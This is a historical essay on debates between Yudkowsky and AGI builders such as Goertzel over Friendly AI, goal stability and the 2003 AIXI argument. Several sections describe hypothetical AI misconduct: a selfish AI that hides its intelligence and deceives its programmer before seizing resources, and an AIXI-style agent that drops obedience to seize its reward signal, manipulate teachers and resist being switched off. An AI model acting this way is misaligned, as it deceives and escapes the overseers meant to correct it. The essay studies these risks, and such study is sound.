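# How the AGI Builders of the 2000s Answered Warnings About Friendly AI

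## Who the AGI builders were and what they were warned about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and reason across most of the domains a person can. Few AI researchers of the 2000s admitted to building one, and those who did belonged to a small circle of start-ups, side projects and e-mail lists. Almost from the start, writers at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence warned them that a working AGI could kill everyone unless its makers had first worked out how to make it a "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the non-profit in 2000, used this term for an AI designed so that its goals stay good for people even after it becomes far more intelligent than they are. The institute was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The builders read the warning and argued with it, but most kept building.

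Ben Goertzel was the most visible of the AGI builders. He took his doctorate in mathematics because the narrow AI of 1980s computer science departments did not interest him. He was chief technology officer of a company called Webmind, then ran Novamente LLC, whose AI engine he designed with his colleague Cassio Pennachin. In 2008 he spun out part of its code into the open-source project OpenCog. Peter Voss had his own company, Adaptive A.I. Shane Legg worked for Goertzel before turning to the mathematics of ideal agents, and later co-founded DeepMind. Bill Hibbard was also part of the circle, more as a critic and theorist than as the head of a project.

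Much of the arguing took place on two e-mail lists, Yudkowsky's SL4 and the AGI list, where Goertzel was most at home. SL4 was named after the top level of a scale Yudkowsky had drawn up to rank how much strangeness about the future a person could take calmly.

### The name and the conferences

Goertzel privately called his subject "real AI", he told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview for MIRI. In about 2002, he and Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing, a collection of chapters by people with ambitious projects. "Real AI" would have annoyed the rest of the profession. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel (2011) recalled e-mailing friends for a better term. Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", which Goertzel thought lacked pizazz, but he had no better idea. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI". Goertzel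 disliked that term because it implied that existing systems were "weak", and because philosophers used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He later learned that Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had written of artificial general intelligence in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

Springer's record shows that it published the hardcover of Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* on 30 November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007. Goertzel's 2011 post gives 2005, as does TechRadar's 2024 profile *Well the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad*, which also credits the name jointly to Goertzel, Legg and Voss. Most of the material was several years older. Goertzel dated it to 2002 and 2003 in his preface to the circle's next volume, Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), so the first book mostly shows the field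 as it stood during the early list arguments. Voss wrote the fourth of its twelve chapters and Yudkowsky the last. In their preface, Goertzel and Pennachin distinguished AGI from ordinary AI research as work "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". They were serious about the short term, and people who expected to succeed soon could hardly treat the warning as a problem for later generations.

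The conferences began as a way to raise funds. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that one main aim of his community-building was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers for his own projects. In 2005 he began working with Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main cause was human immortality, and persuaded him that AGI would be a good way to achieve it. Klein approached investors with little success and decided that AGI first needed a better reputation. So the two held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006 (dblp, *AGI 2006*). Admission was free, and Klein paid most of the cost from his limited savings. Goertzel was struck by how many AI researchers there had AGI ambitions, or even AGI projects, but had kept quiet for fear of what colleagues would think.

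That first workshop ended with two panels, one on how soon AGI might come and one on how to "more greatly ensure" that it would be responsible. Goertzel and Wang published both. The first full conference followed at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008, according to dblp's *AGI 2008*, and the conference became annual. Goertzel deliberately kept the series neutral about methods, so logicians, brain modellers and researchers who favoured pure mathematics all spoke there.

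### The warning of 2001

Yudkowsky (2001) had set out the warning years earlier, on 15 June 2001, in the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He defined Friendly AI by outward behaviour. An AI advanced enough to make real-world plans was Friendly if its actions benefited people and did not harm them. He also ruled out solutions that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because neither condition would last as the machine improved.

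He first criticized the habit of picturing an AI as a kind of person. He argued that human motives are complex machinery that evolution took millions of years to assemble, and that they won't appear in source code on their own. A man who is punched on the nose punches back, but a young AI might just register an unwelcome event and decide not to stand there next time. To come up with retaliation on its own, it would need a concept of hostility, a notion of itself as the target, and some reason to think that hitting back would help.

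Much of this could reassure builders, as Yudkowsky intended. An AI without evolved resentment would not rebel like a Hollywood robot. But by the same reasoning, it would also lack kindness and ordinary good sense. He imagined an AI trained to run a city's traffic that treats congestion as bad in itself, rather than bad because people want to get somewhere. It might begin running over pedestrians to improve speeds, without ill will and without any idea that hitting them was wrong.

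The second part of the warning was about speed. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence too fast for people to intervene. Yudkowsky put it at "days or hours" in his glossary and at "weeks or hours" elsewhere in the same work. The AI would get there through self-modification, which means changing its own code or design, usually to become more capable, and each improvement would make the next one easier to find. Because the usual reassurance that somebody can always pull the plug would no longer hold, he required that the first version to pass human level contain no unrecoverable errors.

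He gave two separate arguments for planning around this. The first was that a designer should prepare for more than the expected load. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, while someone designing the bridge should assume ten times as much, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, an AI that stays Friendly with vast powers will presumably stay Friendly when directing traffic, but one that stays Friendly when directing traffic might not do so with vast powers. By his rough arithmetic, billions of lives were at stake in the superhuman case and a few million in the traffic case, so a 0.1% chance of the first should count about as much as certainty of the second. His other argument was that he thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome anyway. People often confused the two arguments in later disputes, but a builder who thought the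 forecast was wrong, as Goertzel did, still had to answer the argument about the bridge.

Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to try to lock goals in place in a machine that could rewrite itself: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." His model was Gandhi, who was free to become evil but did not, because he thought it would be a bad thing to do. An AI with the right goals would protect them for the same reason. The outcome then depends on getting the goals right at the start, and on what the machine does about the mistakes its programmers are nearly certain to make.

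Yudkowsky divided the work into "content" (making particular decisions correctly), "acquisition" (being able to learn what is right) and "structure" (wanting to learn it). He considered theories of content, which people love to argue about, worse than useless without the other two. A well-meaning programmer can answer an AI's moral questions, but the answers help only if the AI has some reason to care about them. His proposed structure was an AI that treats its present goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, much as a scientist treats a theory. If a programmer said "that was wrong", the AI would take the remark as evidence about what it should have been aiming at, and would have no motive to defend its old goals against correction. The proposal ran to hundreds of pages but was still a sketch, with no working system behind it. It does show that he was asking builders for a mechanism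 rather than evidence of their good character.

He also thought the danger would grow with time, because faster computers lower the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to make it Friendly. With enough computing power, any good hacker might build one, perhaps by accident. If computing power became so plentiful that cutting corners gave a project the lead, he thought humanity might survive ten leading competitors but not a hundred.

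Even so, *Creating Friendly AI* is more cheerful than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky expected even an all-out project to devote at most a tenth as much programmer effort to Friendliness as to the rest of the AI. He opposed both regulating the technology and giving it up. While giving his warning in 2001, he and the Institute also planned to build their own AI, which might hold "nearly absolute physical power" and use it to see humanity safely through whatever came next. He wrote that trying hard to build a Friendly AI was safer than not trying, waiting, or letting nanotechnology arrive first.

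### Partners as well as opponents

The first page of *Creating Friendly AI* carries an endorsement from Goertzel, then of Webmind, who called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Yudkowsky was trying to convince him, but despite this praise, Goertzel kept working without waiting for the problem to be solved.

The ties later became financial. In 2008 the Institute and Novamente provided the seed money for OpenCog, and Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the Institute. He described the arrangement in his 2010 essay on the Institute's "Scary Idea", which the IEET, a futurist think tank, posted on its site. By his account, OpenCog was the only research he directed there, and others ran the rest. The relationship faded after Tyler Emerson handed leadership of the Institute to Michael Vassar. Goertzel eventually gave up the title after the Institute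 decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its focus, and he stayed on as an adviser. This is only his version, but he told it without bitterness in an essay attacking the Institute's central belief, which makes it easier to believe.

Goertzel was still an adviser in 2013, when Muehlhauser asked him how MIRI might found a field of Friendly AI research as he had founded one for AGI. Goertzel doubted the name would ever catch on and leaned towards "beneficial". He also thought MIRI had framed its problem too narrowly, around the first self-improving machines, and would put off people who worried about the same future in other terms. He asked whether researchers were already working on Friendly AI in secret, as some had been on AGI, and said founding the field would be harder if they weren't.

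So nobody in this dispute could claim to be unaware of the other side. These ties also put the Institute in an odd position. It helped pay for OpenCog's code in the same year that its best-known writer was publicly explaining why he had stopped trying to build AGI himself.

### Yudkowsky turns on his own designs

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, traced the change to late 2002, when he worked out what his 1997 AI proposals would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He concluded that they would have been fatal. He thought it would be vain to tell himself that he had nearly destroyed the world, but he also refused to excuse himself on the grounds that he had never had code ready to run. He compared his proposals to a plan to build a gun, load it and put it to his own head, and he gave his judgement no credit for his not having got round to it.

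The young Yudkowsky had believed that the Singularity, the coming of greater-than-human intelligence, could not go wrong, because if humanity lasted long enough to reach it, the result would be too smart to be corrupted. By 2001 he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI and written about it at length, but he had still not said "stop". He later wrote that he had accepted the possibility of failure the way a teenager who skips the seat belt accepts the possibility of a crash. *Creating Friendly AI*, the work Goertzel had praised, therefore predates Yudkowsky's change of mind, and the builders who argued with him from 2003 onwards faced a stricter position than the one they had first read.

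Yudkowsky thought status was part of what had kept him going. In AGI circles, a person could earn some respect by saying "I have code" or "I'll have code when I have funding", but none by saying "I don't know how to do this yet". He suspected that others felt the same pressure, and he was especially critical of builders who said that pausing for safety would only let a more careless project win. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* suggests that the possibility of being beaten feels more real to such builders than the possibility of making a fatal mistake themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking, and that he had used the argument himself. His new rule was to go no further until he knew positively that the ground was safe.

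This memoir was written six years after the event and shaped as a lesson, so the single moment of insight may be tidier than what happened. Its argument also has a gap, because the danger of one young man's 1997 designs does not show that Novamente was dangerous. The memoir does show that a clever and well-meaning builder could feel sure of himself for years on grounds he later found worthless. That example was available to any builder who offered his own confidence as a reason for trust.

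In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a reader called Shane, whom another commenter addressed as Shane Legg, objected that trying to solve Friendliness before having a concrete AGI design was itself risky. He argued that anyone who tried would probably miss something important, and would probably finish after somebody else had built the first powerful machine. The other commenter replied that there is no point in arriving sooner at a place you don't know to be good. This answers the worry about losing the race if an unsafe AGI is worth nothing to the winner. It is a much weaker answer to Shane's other point, that it is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows what kind of machine it is. The commenter partly conceded this point, saying that work on AGI might teach something useful about Friendliness, provided one did it to learn and not to build.

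## Ben Goertzel's Novamente: values taught by experience

In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind's office in New York, where Goertzel and his colleagues were openly trying to build AGI alongside commercial products. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky came to persuade them to perhaps stop, or at least to think much harder about making the result good for everyone. Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself, and Goertzel still regards this as a contradiction.

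Goertzel wrote that account about a quarter of a century later, in reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the word "stop" may partly reflect Yudkowsky's later views. An e-mail from October 2000 suggests a milder aim. Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that Goertzel seemed to expect a Friendly AI that grew more intelligent slowly and kept working within a human economy. He hoped to convince Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. He was making the argument about the bridge some months before *Creating Friendly AI* came out.

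Goertzel had posted his view to the SL4 list three weeks earlier, in a message that Brian Atkins (2000), a director of the Singularity Institute, forwarded to another list. He had no "big" concerns about AI turning evil from its own motives, and worried more about evil people using it. He argued that AIs on the internet would have no inbuilt urge to attack, because they would do well by being useful to people and would not grow up among predators and prey.

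With this answer he enclosed part of a forthcoming book describing long arguments about machine morality on Webmind's internal "tech list". To make a Webmind (one copy of the system) compassionate, the staff would program its happiness to rise when it sensed that those it dealt with were happy. Goertzel saw that this could not be the only motive, or the machines would keep each other happy with meaningless chatter and learn nothing. He expected that compassion, combined with rewards for finding patterns and satisfying users, would make the whole group more intelligent. The company's simulations supported this, although it had not yet built a large network of Webminds.

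But one selfish Webmind in a community of helpers would have an advantage. Other owners would copy it, and the compassionate society would break down. Since no authority could keep selfish machines off the internet, the others would have to shun them, but a selfish machine could learn to fake the signs of compassion. Goertzel expected greater intelligence to help the deceivers about as much as the detectors. He put his hope in adaptability, because in a decade or so Webminds might rewrite their own code to make themselves less violent.

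This does not fit well with the reassurance he had just given SL4 that AIs would lack aggression because they would not evolve as animals did. The Webminds in his book compete, reproduce and acquire instincts under evolutionary pressure. He was thinking about deceptive machines as early as 2000, but mainly as a danger to other machines. He also counted on AIs' ability to rewrite their own code to keep them peaceful, though this was the ability that worried Yudkowsky most.

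### Friendliness as a node in a network

Novamente, the successor to Webmind, was a small operation, with a team that included 15 programmers and scientists, according to Goertzel's CV of May 2021. The system stored knowledge as a network of nodes and links, in which a node could stand for a concept, a feeling or a goal. Yudkowsky had asked for an account of the system's goals, and on 8 March 2002 Goertzel posted a few paragraphs he had just typed for a chapter of a book about Novamente.

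Yudkowsky wanted a strict hierarchy, in which an AI would pursue other goals only so far as it believed they served Friendliness. Novamente had no built-in hierarchy, but in *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) thought that suitable settings could produce much the same effect. The programmers would constantly feed activation, which works roughly like attention, to a node called MaximizeFriendliness, and the system would pursue that goal avidly. They would also encourage it to form "inheritance" links from its other goals to this node. An inheritance link marks one thing as a special case of another, as a cat is of an animal. Answering a user's question, for example, would then count as one way of maximizing friendliness, and the system would keep trying to link its other goals to friendliness in the same way.

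These settings determine how strongly the system pursues the goal and how much it subordinates to that goal. They do not define "friendly", a weakness Goertzel found in both his own scheme and Yudkowsky's.

### How a small error becomes the new standard

Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to protect its goal as it modified itself. Goertzel thought such an AI would almost inevitably make a mistake at some point. It would rewrite part of itself, intending to stay Friendly, but end up slightly worse at judging what is friendly. It would then have to use this worse judgement to evaluate its next rewrite. It might approve a change that the original AI would have rejected, making its judgement worse again. The result is goal drift, a gradual change in the AI's aims that happens without it ever deciding to stop being Friendly.

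Such losses could mount up fast. As an illustration, with numbers that are not Goertzel's, suppose each rewrite preserves a fraction 1 − ε of the AI's accuracy about what is friendly, and nothing ever restores the rest. After n rewrites, the fraction left is (1 − ε)^n. After 300 rewrites, about 5% remains if ε is 0.01, and about 74% if ε is 0.001. To keep 95% over 300 rewrites, the AI could lose only about one part in 6,000 each time.

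Regular correction can stop this decline. Suppose that after each rewrite, a correction recovers a tenth of whatever accuracy is missing. With the same 1% losses, accuracy then levels off at about 92% of its original level, however many rewrites follow. So a great deal depends on whether a reliable correction exists and keeps working as the AI changes.

Goertzel also argued that the AI's concept of Friendliness might change without any error, through successful rewrites. One could give the AI a further goal of keeping the concept fixed, but he thought that would be very hard to ensure, because every concept in Novamente took its meaning from its relations to a huge number of others. After a major rewrite, the Friendliness node might look exactly the same but mean something different. A superhuman Novamente might discover how to keep meanings fixed, but perhaps only after the meanings of its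 own concepts had changed.

Yudkowsky feared almost the opposite. In an e-mail earlier that year, he wrote that without extra machinery an AI's goals would be permanently stable, even where people would regard them as stupid or wrong, because nearly any change to a goal looks bad when judged by that goal. His design therefore left an AI's goals open to correction.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued the point on SL4 in May 2002. Goertzel compared an AI's goals to the weather, where intuitive arguments for stability had seemed persuasive until scientists understood Edward Lorenz's work on chaos. He expected that the real study of goal stability would have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. In *Re: supergoal stability*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that a mind trying to improve itself does not drift at random, and that anyone who saw only drift would miss the forces that make the changes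 more than that.

This is a fair answer to the formula alone, because an AI that wants to stay Friendly will look for its own mistakes. It doesn't fully answer Goertzel's case, in which the AI would be looking for mistakes with the same judgement that had gone wrong. That AI would need an outside check, which the programmers provided in Yudkowsky's design.

Goertzel proposed a similar remedy. He observed that people who often talk to each other tend to keep the same meanings for their concepts, and that this is a large part of culture. He thought a Novamente living among friendly people would therefore be more likely to keep a human notion of friendliness. He added that this was no "demonstrable panacea", and the doubt is reasonable. Conversation helps keep a mind's concepts stable when it needs others to understand it, but a machine far more intelligent than the people around it may not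 have that need. Human notions of right and wrong also drift, as Goertzel soon stressed.

### Easy values and Hard values

Two months after the post, Goertzel made his own proposal in *Thoughts on AI Morality* (2002), where he argued that Yudkowsky had put the wrong sort of value at the top of an AI's values. He believed that minds tend towards a structure he called the "dual network", in which more abstract concepts control the more concrete ones below them. Being good to humans is a rather concrete value, so he thought that if programmers put it above everything else, the AI would eventually rearrange its values into the more natural order, with unpredictable results.

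He also thought it was a strange thing for a radically nonhuman mind to care about most. Humans share a biology and many basic values, yet they still disagree about issues such as capital punishment, which most Americans accepted and many other nations considered barbaric. It would be foolish to expect a machine built on other principles to arrive at modern Western morals on its own.

Goertzel admitted that the dual network was only a hypothesis, which he had pieced together by intuition from several disciplines. He also admitted that nobody had a theory for calculating the probability that Friendliness would fail under self-modification. He thought this probability was extremely high, while Yudkowsky seemed to think it was fairly low.

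Goertzel divided the values he wanted in an AGI into "Easy" and "Hard" ones, according to how hard they would be to program. The Easy values included creating new patterns, keeping a diversity of them, preserving old patterns that had proved useful, and maintaining the system's own health. A program can measure these mathematically without knowing anything about people. The Hard values included preserving life and caring about the happiness of humans and other living beings. A young AGI would have no concept of life or happiness, and he thought these concepts were too subtle for anyone to program in fully formed.

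Goertzel included the system's health on the list because his team found, in experiments with early prototypes, that they had to build in a goal of self-preservation. A primitive system needed to treat using up all its memory as bad immediately, without deriving this from the good of the universe. Goertzel thought that an AGI could in principle do without such a goal, since it could work out that its survival was useful to others, and that programmers might remove the goal later. The need for this goal is one of the few points in the essay based on experiments.

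Novamente received its Easy values through a PleasureNode, a rough equivalent of the signals that carry pleasure into the human brain. The programmers wired the node so that its satisfaction rose when the system created new patterns, knew a diverse set of them or preserved valuable old ones. The system's simplest goal was to increase this satisfaction. To do so over a long period, it would have to learn intermediate goals, many with no obvious connection to pleasure.

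Goertzel considered two ways to teach the Hard values. Programmers could wait until the system had formed its own concept of human happiness and then wire that concept to the PleasureNode. But Novamente spread each concept over many nodes and links, so the programmers would have trouble finding it and might alter it by connecting it artificially. He also expected a self-modifying system to undo such changes. The other method was for human teachers to give the system pleasure directly and repeatedly in the presence of living things and happy people, until it learned to value them.

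Training required a machine that could tell when a person was happy, and Novamente could not. Goertzel was putting off work on vision and hearing for at least a couple of years because he considered it easier than the other problems. He saw the risk that a system unable to recognize life and happiness might become superhumanly intelligent while working on mathematics or weather data, and never learn whether anyone was happy. Teachers also could not instil the Hard values until the system had the right concepts, and by then its mind might be too complex for them to influence much. In 2002 nobody had a system on which to test how well taught values hold, though language models have since made such tests possible.

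Goertzel wrote that it was "anybody's guess" whether a system would keep its values while rewriting itself beyond human understanding. He guessed that the Easy values had a better chance than the Hard ones, which he thought had "at least a prayer of survival" if they sat beneath suitable abstract values. This is an alarming estimate for a safety plan because the Hard values were the ones that protected people. An AGI that kept only the Easy values would go on creating and preserving patterns, but would have no particular reason to keep human beings among them.

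Yudkowsky (2002) replied within days of the essay in *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, objecting that Goertzel had confused how a mind sorts its concepts with how it organizes its goals. Furniture is a more abstract concept than a chair, but people usually want a chair. Goals tend to centre on this middle level, where things are easiest to picture and handle, and he thought much of Friendliness belonged there too. Even very abstract goals could be stable, he argued, if the AI had known examples to tie them to and kept getting feedback, perhaps only from a programmer pressing a yes-or-no button. He was right that Goertzel had given no strong reason why a mind's most general concepts should also be its highest goals, but his own alternative again relied on the AI continuing to respect the feedback it was given.

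### "AI Buddha" or "AI Big Brother"

By February 2004 Goertzel had developed his preference for abstract values into a programme for the whole future. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) used "Transcension" for a fundamental change, fast or slow, that technology causes in the nature of life and mind. He wanted the minds that existed afterwards to follow a principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth, which meant maximizing happiness, growth and choice. He defined growth as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe.

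Goertzel added choice because an AI that cared only for happiness and growth might painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones. But choice was only one of three aims. When two beings wanted incompatible things, the principle favoured the one whose choice would lead to more happiness and growth overall. Under that rule, a human seems unlikely to prevail often against a superintelligence.

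Goertzel saw two serious options. An "AI Buddha" would start from Voluntary Joyous Growth, modify itself repeatedly and become vastly more intelligent than people. An "AI Big Brother", which he also called a Singularity Steward, would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would not try to improve itself. It would keep the human condition roughly as it was, watch everyone, and stop anyone from developing technology that could destroy the species. In an extreme case, it might alter the brains of AGI researchers who were determined to launch a Singularity.

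Goertzel considered the Steward much easier to design, since it only had to stay the same. The harder problem was political, because whichever power bloc built the Steward would probably use it for its own ends. He disliked the idea but accepted that it might be the best option, and said that the AI Buddha he preferred was even riskier.

Goertzel was more relaxed about the danger that worried the Institute most, a "Megalomaniac AI" that seizes all the processing power it can get. He thought this fear came mainly from picturing machines as people, and that somebody would probably have to program in a lust for power to get such a machine. Yet elsewhere in the essay he imagined superhuman AIs concluding that the matter and energy devoted to humans would produce more joy and growth in some other form. The principle he was recommending could lead them to this conclusion without any lust for power,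 and people's main protection would be the value placed on choice.

Part of Goertzel's disagreement with Yudkowsky was about values rather than risk. He wrote that he did not know whether humanity's survival was best in some general sense, although he had a strong personal bias in favour of it and would never act against his own species. He cared more about a universe full of joy, growth and choice than about whether the human race lasted for millions of years. He said he was being deliberately outrageous in parts of this discussion. Still, someone with this view can accept a gamble that would horrify someone who puts human survival first.

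Goertzel's practical plan began with research on AI below the human level, done as rapidly, intensely and carefully as possible. The researchers would then present their findings to the public, and a broad group of people would weigh the dangers. If self-modifying AGI looked too frightening, they would build a Steward and go on very slowly. If the dangers seemed acceptable compared with those of other technologies, they would create AGIs as fast as possible and teach them good values. In either case, the last step was "Hope for the best!"

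Under Goertzel's plan, research becomes dangerous somewhere between the moderately intelligent systems used for experiments and the self-modifying ones that might outgrow control. He did not say where, and he named no ability that should halt the work or test result that would count as too frightening. He also argued against waiting long, because people might get molecular nanotechnology and radical genetic engineering first and destroy themselves. He conceded that experiments on simple systems would ultimately be of limited value, because a Transcension makes earlier understanding obsolete.

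So Goertzel's confidence in continuing rested on his system's weakness and his expectation of learning much more before it became strong, not on a belief that he had solved the problem. The system was indeed weak. It could not recognize a happy person and was nowhere near able to take over the world. But this reason for confidence would disappear as the project succeeded. He would then have to rely on what he had learned, which required a long enough stage in which the systems were intelligent enough for him to learn from but still too weak to do great harm. In 2002 he had allowed that a hard takeoff was plausible, with estimates running from minutes to years, and at the short end there would be hardly any such stage. Even at the long end, somebody would have to recognize that the stage was ending, and Yudkowsky had already challenged him in 2003 over whether he would.

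## The 2003 argument over AIXI: would a builder notice a failure in time?

Yudkowsky made this challenge on the AGI list early in 2003, and began by trying to state Goertzel's position fairly. As he understood it, Goertzel thought nobody could realistically work out a theory of AI morality in advance. Programmers would instead raise a young AI, reward it for behaving well and come to understand the deeper issues along the way. The hard part was getting an AGI to work at all, and anyone who managed that would learn from the experience how to make it moral.

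Goertzel called this "almost a good summary" but said it missed how uncertain he was. He was not at all sure that an informal theory would be enough for a programmer to build an AGI that was good for people. As the work went on, it might become clear that he needed a systematic theory before he could proceed safely, but he didn't think it was clear yet. He also doubted that anyone knew enough about AGI to write such a theory, and thought the way to learn more was to experiment with AGI systems. He expected mathematical theory to become really useful only when it developed together with practical work, and said that Shane Legg expected more from it than he did.

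This correction changed little for Yudkowsky, because Goertzel was still relying on experience to find out whether he needed a theory. Yudkowsky was worried about what he called silent failure, in which an AI behaves as its makers expect until it is too capable to stop, and only then shows that its goals were wrong. Until then, the makers' experience with the AI would lead them to believe that all was well.

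### The selfish AI that looks well taught

His example was a programmer who mistakenly believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence can grow at most linearly. So the programmer builds a completely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation serves its interests. The young AI depends on him for most of its information, and he punishes it whenever it fails to cooperate. Under these conditions cooperation does serve its interests, so the AI cooperates, as the programmer's theory predicted.

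Past a certain level of intelligence, the AI realizes the programmer was wrong on both points. It can gain more by turning people into computing hardware than by trading with them, and its intelligence can grow far faster than he expects. It also understands deception, because the programmer could not explain why cooperation is beneficial without explaining what it protects against. The AI now tells him about a future economy in which humans and AIs grow enormously rich together. It hides its level of intelligence and offers to design a better antibiotic if he will let it experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, it has converted the solar system into computing hardware. Yudkowsky thought it would take much less time, but allowed a year because Goertzel expected slower growth.

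In the early stage of this story, the AI isn't hiding anything. It behaves well because good behaviour pays, so even a programmer who could read its plans might find nothing alarming in them. A little probability theory shows why watching it longer doesn't help. After observing some behaviour, the programmer should multiply his earlier odds that the AI is good rather than selfish by

P(behaviour | good AI) / P(behaviour | selfish AI)

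If a selfish AI would have behaved equally well, this ratio is 1, and years of good behaviour leave the odds where they started.

An experimenter could try to escape this trap with tests in which bad behaviour seems to benefit the AI but can do no harm. Suppose a selfish AI would give in to one temptation in a hundred and a good AI would never do so. If an AI passed 300 of these tests without giving in, the odds that it was good would rise about twentyfold. But the experimenter must first think of selfishness as a danger, which the programmer in the example does not, and an AI clever enough to recognize a test could behave well in it. Experience can therefore help show whether a theory is needed, but only to someone who already has some idea of what might go wrong.

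However, that idea need not be a systematic theory. Yudkowsky told Goertzel that without such a theory, Goertzel could not know whether he needed one. But Yudkowsky's own example took a few paragraphs and would be enough to suggest a useful experiment. The example was also an easy case. Goertzel did not plan to build a selfish AI, but Novamente's teachers were going to train it by giving it pleasure, and it might have learned to value the pleasure rather than the people.

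### An agent with no missing parts

Yudkowsky turned to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximizing agent, to show that the danger was not limited to hypothetical programmers. Hutter described AIXI in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a report dated 17 January 2003 that later appeared in Goertzel and Pennachin's book (Hutter 2007).

AIXI works in steps. At each one it takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It does not know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It discards any program that does not fit what it has seen so far. Each remaining program q gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then finds the plan p with the largest value of

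Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(p, q)

Here R(p, q) is the total reward AIXI would collect, up to some distant final step, by following plan p in the world that q describes. A plan specifies what to do after every possible observation. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and recalculates. So it always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, treating simpler worlds as more probable.

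An invented example shows how such an agent could fail silently. Suppose only two programs still fit what AIXI has seen. Under the first, its teachers will switch it off if it tries to seize control of its reward; under the second, the attempt will succeed. The first program is three bits shorter, so it has eight times the weight. Obeying the teachers brings a total reward of 80 under either program, while trying to seize control brings 0 under the first and 100 under the second. The weighted average for trying to seize control is 100/9, or about 11, so AIXI obeys. If a later observation rules out the first program, that average rises to 100 and AIXI stops obeying, even though its goal has not changed.

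Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He regarded this as a general problem that successful AI would cause, not one specific to AIXI. If there were no people to manipulate, AIXI might tamper with its reward signal directly, but he thought the long-term damage would probably deter it, as it deters most people from taking hard drugs. This comparison is weak because an agent that has seized its own reward signal still has every reason to keep itself running, since the reward lasts only as long as the machine does. It would want protection from anything that might destroy it or switch it off, and it might take whatever factories and materials this required, without any ill will towards the people using them.

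Later work supports Yudkowsky on this point. Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that AIXI-like agents will generally find and modify whatever in their surroundings produces their rewards, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*. An agent that depended on human users for reward would try to replace them with something more reliable.

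AIXI also appealed to Yudkowsky because nobody could defend it by promising to add something later. He complained that when he pointed out a flaw in a real project, its builder could always say that some future feature would deal with it. He gave the example of Bill Hibbard, whom he had tried to convince that reinforcement (training by reward) could not by itself make an AI Friendly. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was overlooking temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a later reward.

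Hibbard's answer looks less evasive in the surviving e-mails. When Yudkowsky wrote to him in December 2002, the two were arguing about whether controlling the values that reinforce a machine's learning would be enough for safety. Hibbard brought up credit assignment to explain why he was not a behaviourist in the style of B. F. Skinner, a narrower point than the one Yudkowsky remembered. Still, AIXI is a counterexample to the idea that better learning will make a reward-trained machine safe. It already weighs the distant consequences of its actions as well as its information allows, and this makes it better at taking control of its reward.

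### The "practice loss"

Yudkowsky then proposed a test that required no dangerous machine. He asked whether Goertzel would accept a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out the human species, and that Goertzel had failed to see it. Goertzel could keep working on Novamente, but would have to accept that he was not yet ready to try to create a transhuman AI, one more intelligent than any person. Yudkowsky said that he had one practice loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it.

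Goertzel turned down the test. He said he had not thought very hard about AIXI and its implications, and that what he noticed about it would not mean much to him. He was typing at about 90 words a minute between other jobs, had to leave in half an hour for a meeting about possible funding, and then had a paper on gene networks to finish. He hoped to spend 80% of his time on pure AGI work in a couple of years, instead of 30%. He also argued that what he spotted in AIXI in a few spare moments was little evidence of what his whole team would spot in Novamente, which they understood far more deeply.

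Goertzel did know how AIXI worked, and had explained it to the same list in November 2002, in a message that Hutter's website reproduces in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. He described AIXItl, a version limited to programs below a certain length, which would be provably as intelligent as any program of that length, apart from constant factors. But those factors covered the computation needed to try every other program first and might be enormous, so he found the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically". Another contributor thought the computation required might be low enough to reach human-level AGI on ordinary silicon. Goertzel had therefore considered whether AIXI was a practical way to build an AGI, but not what it would do to people if somebody could run it.

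Yudkowsky sympathized with Goertzel about his workload but did not accept it as an excuse. He argued that being too tired to think about a danger did not make it smaller, and that "I was feeling really tired that day" was one of the most likely final epitaphs for the human species. He took Goertzel's lack of time as further evidence that Goertzel wasn't ready.

Yudkowsky had the better case on that narrow question. Goertzel had just said that he was unsure whether his approach would lead to a good outcome, and that he needed to understand much more about AGI before he could judge. Someone that unsure is not ready to create a transhuman AI, regardless of his view of AIXI. Goertzel could have conceded this and kept working on Novamente.

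### Whether failure on AIXI carries over to Novamente

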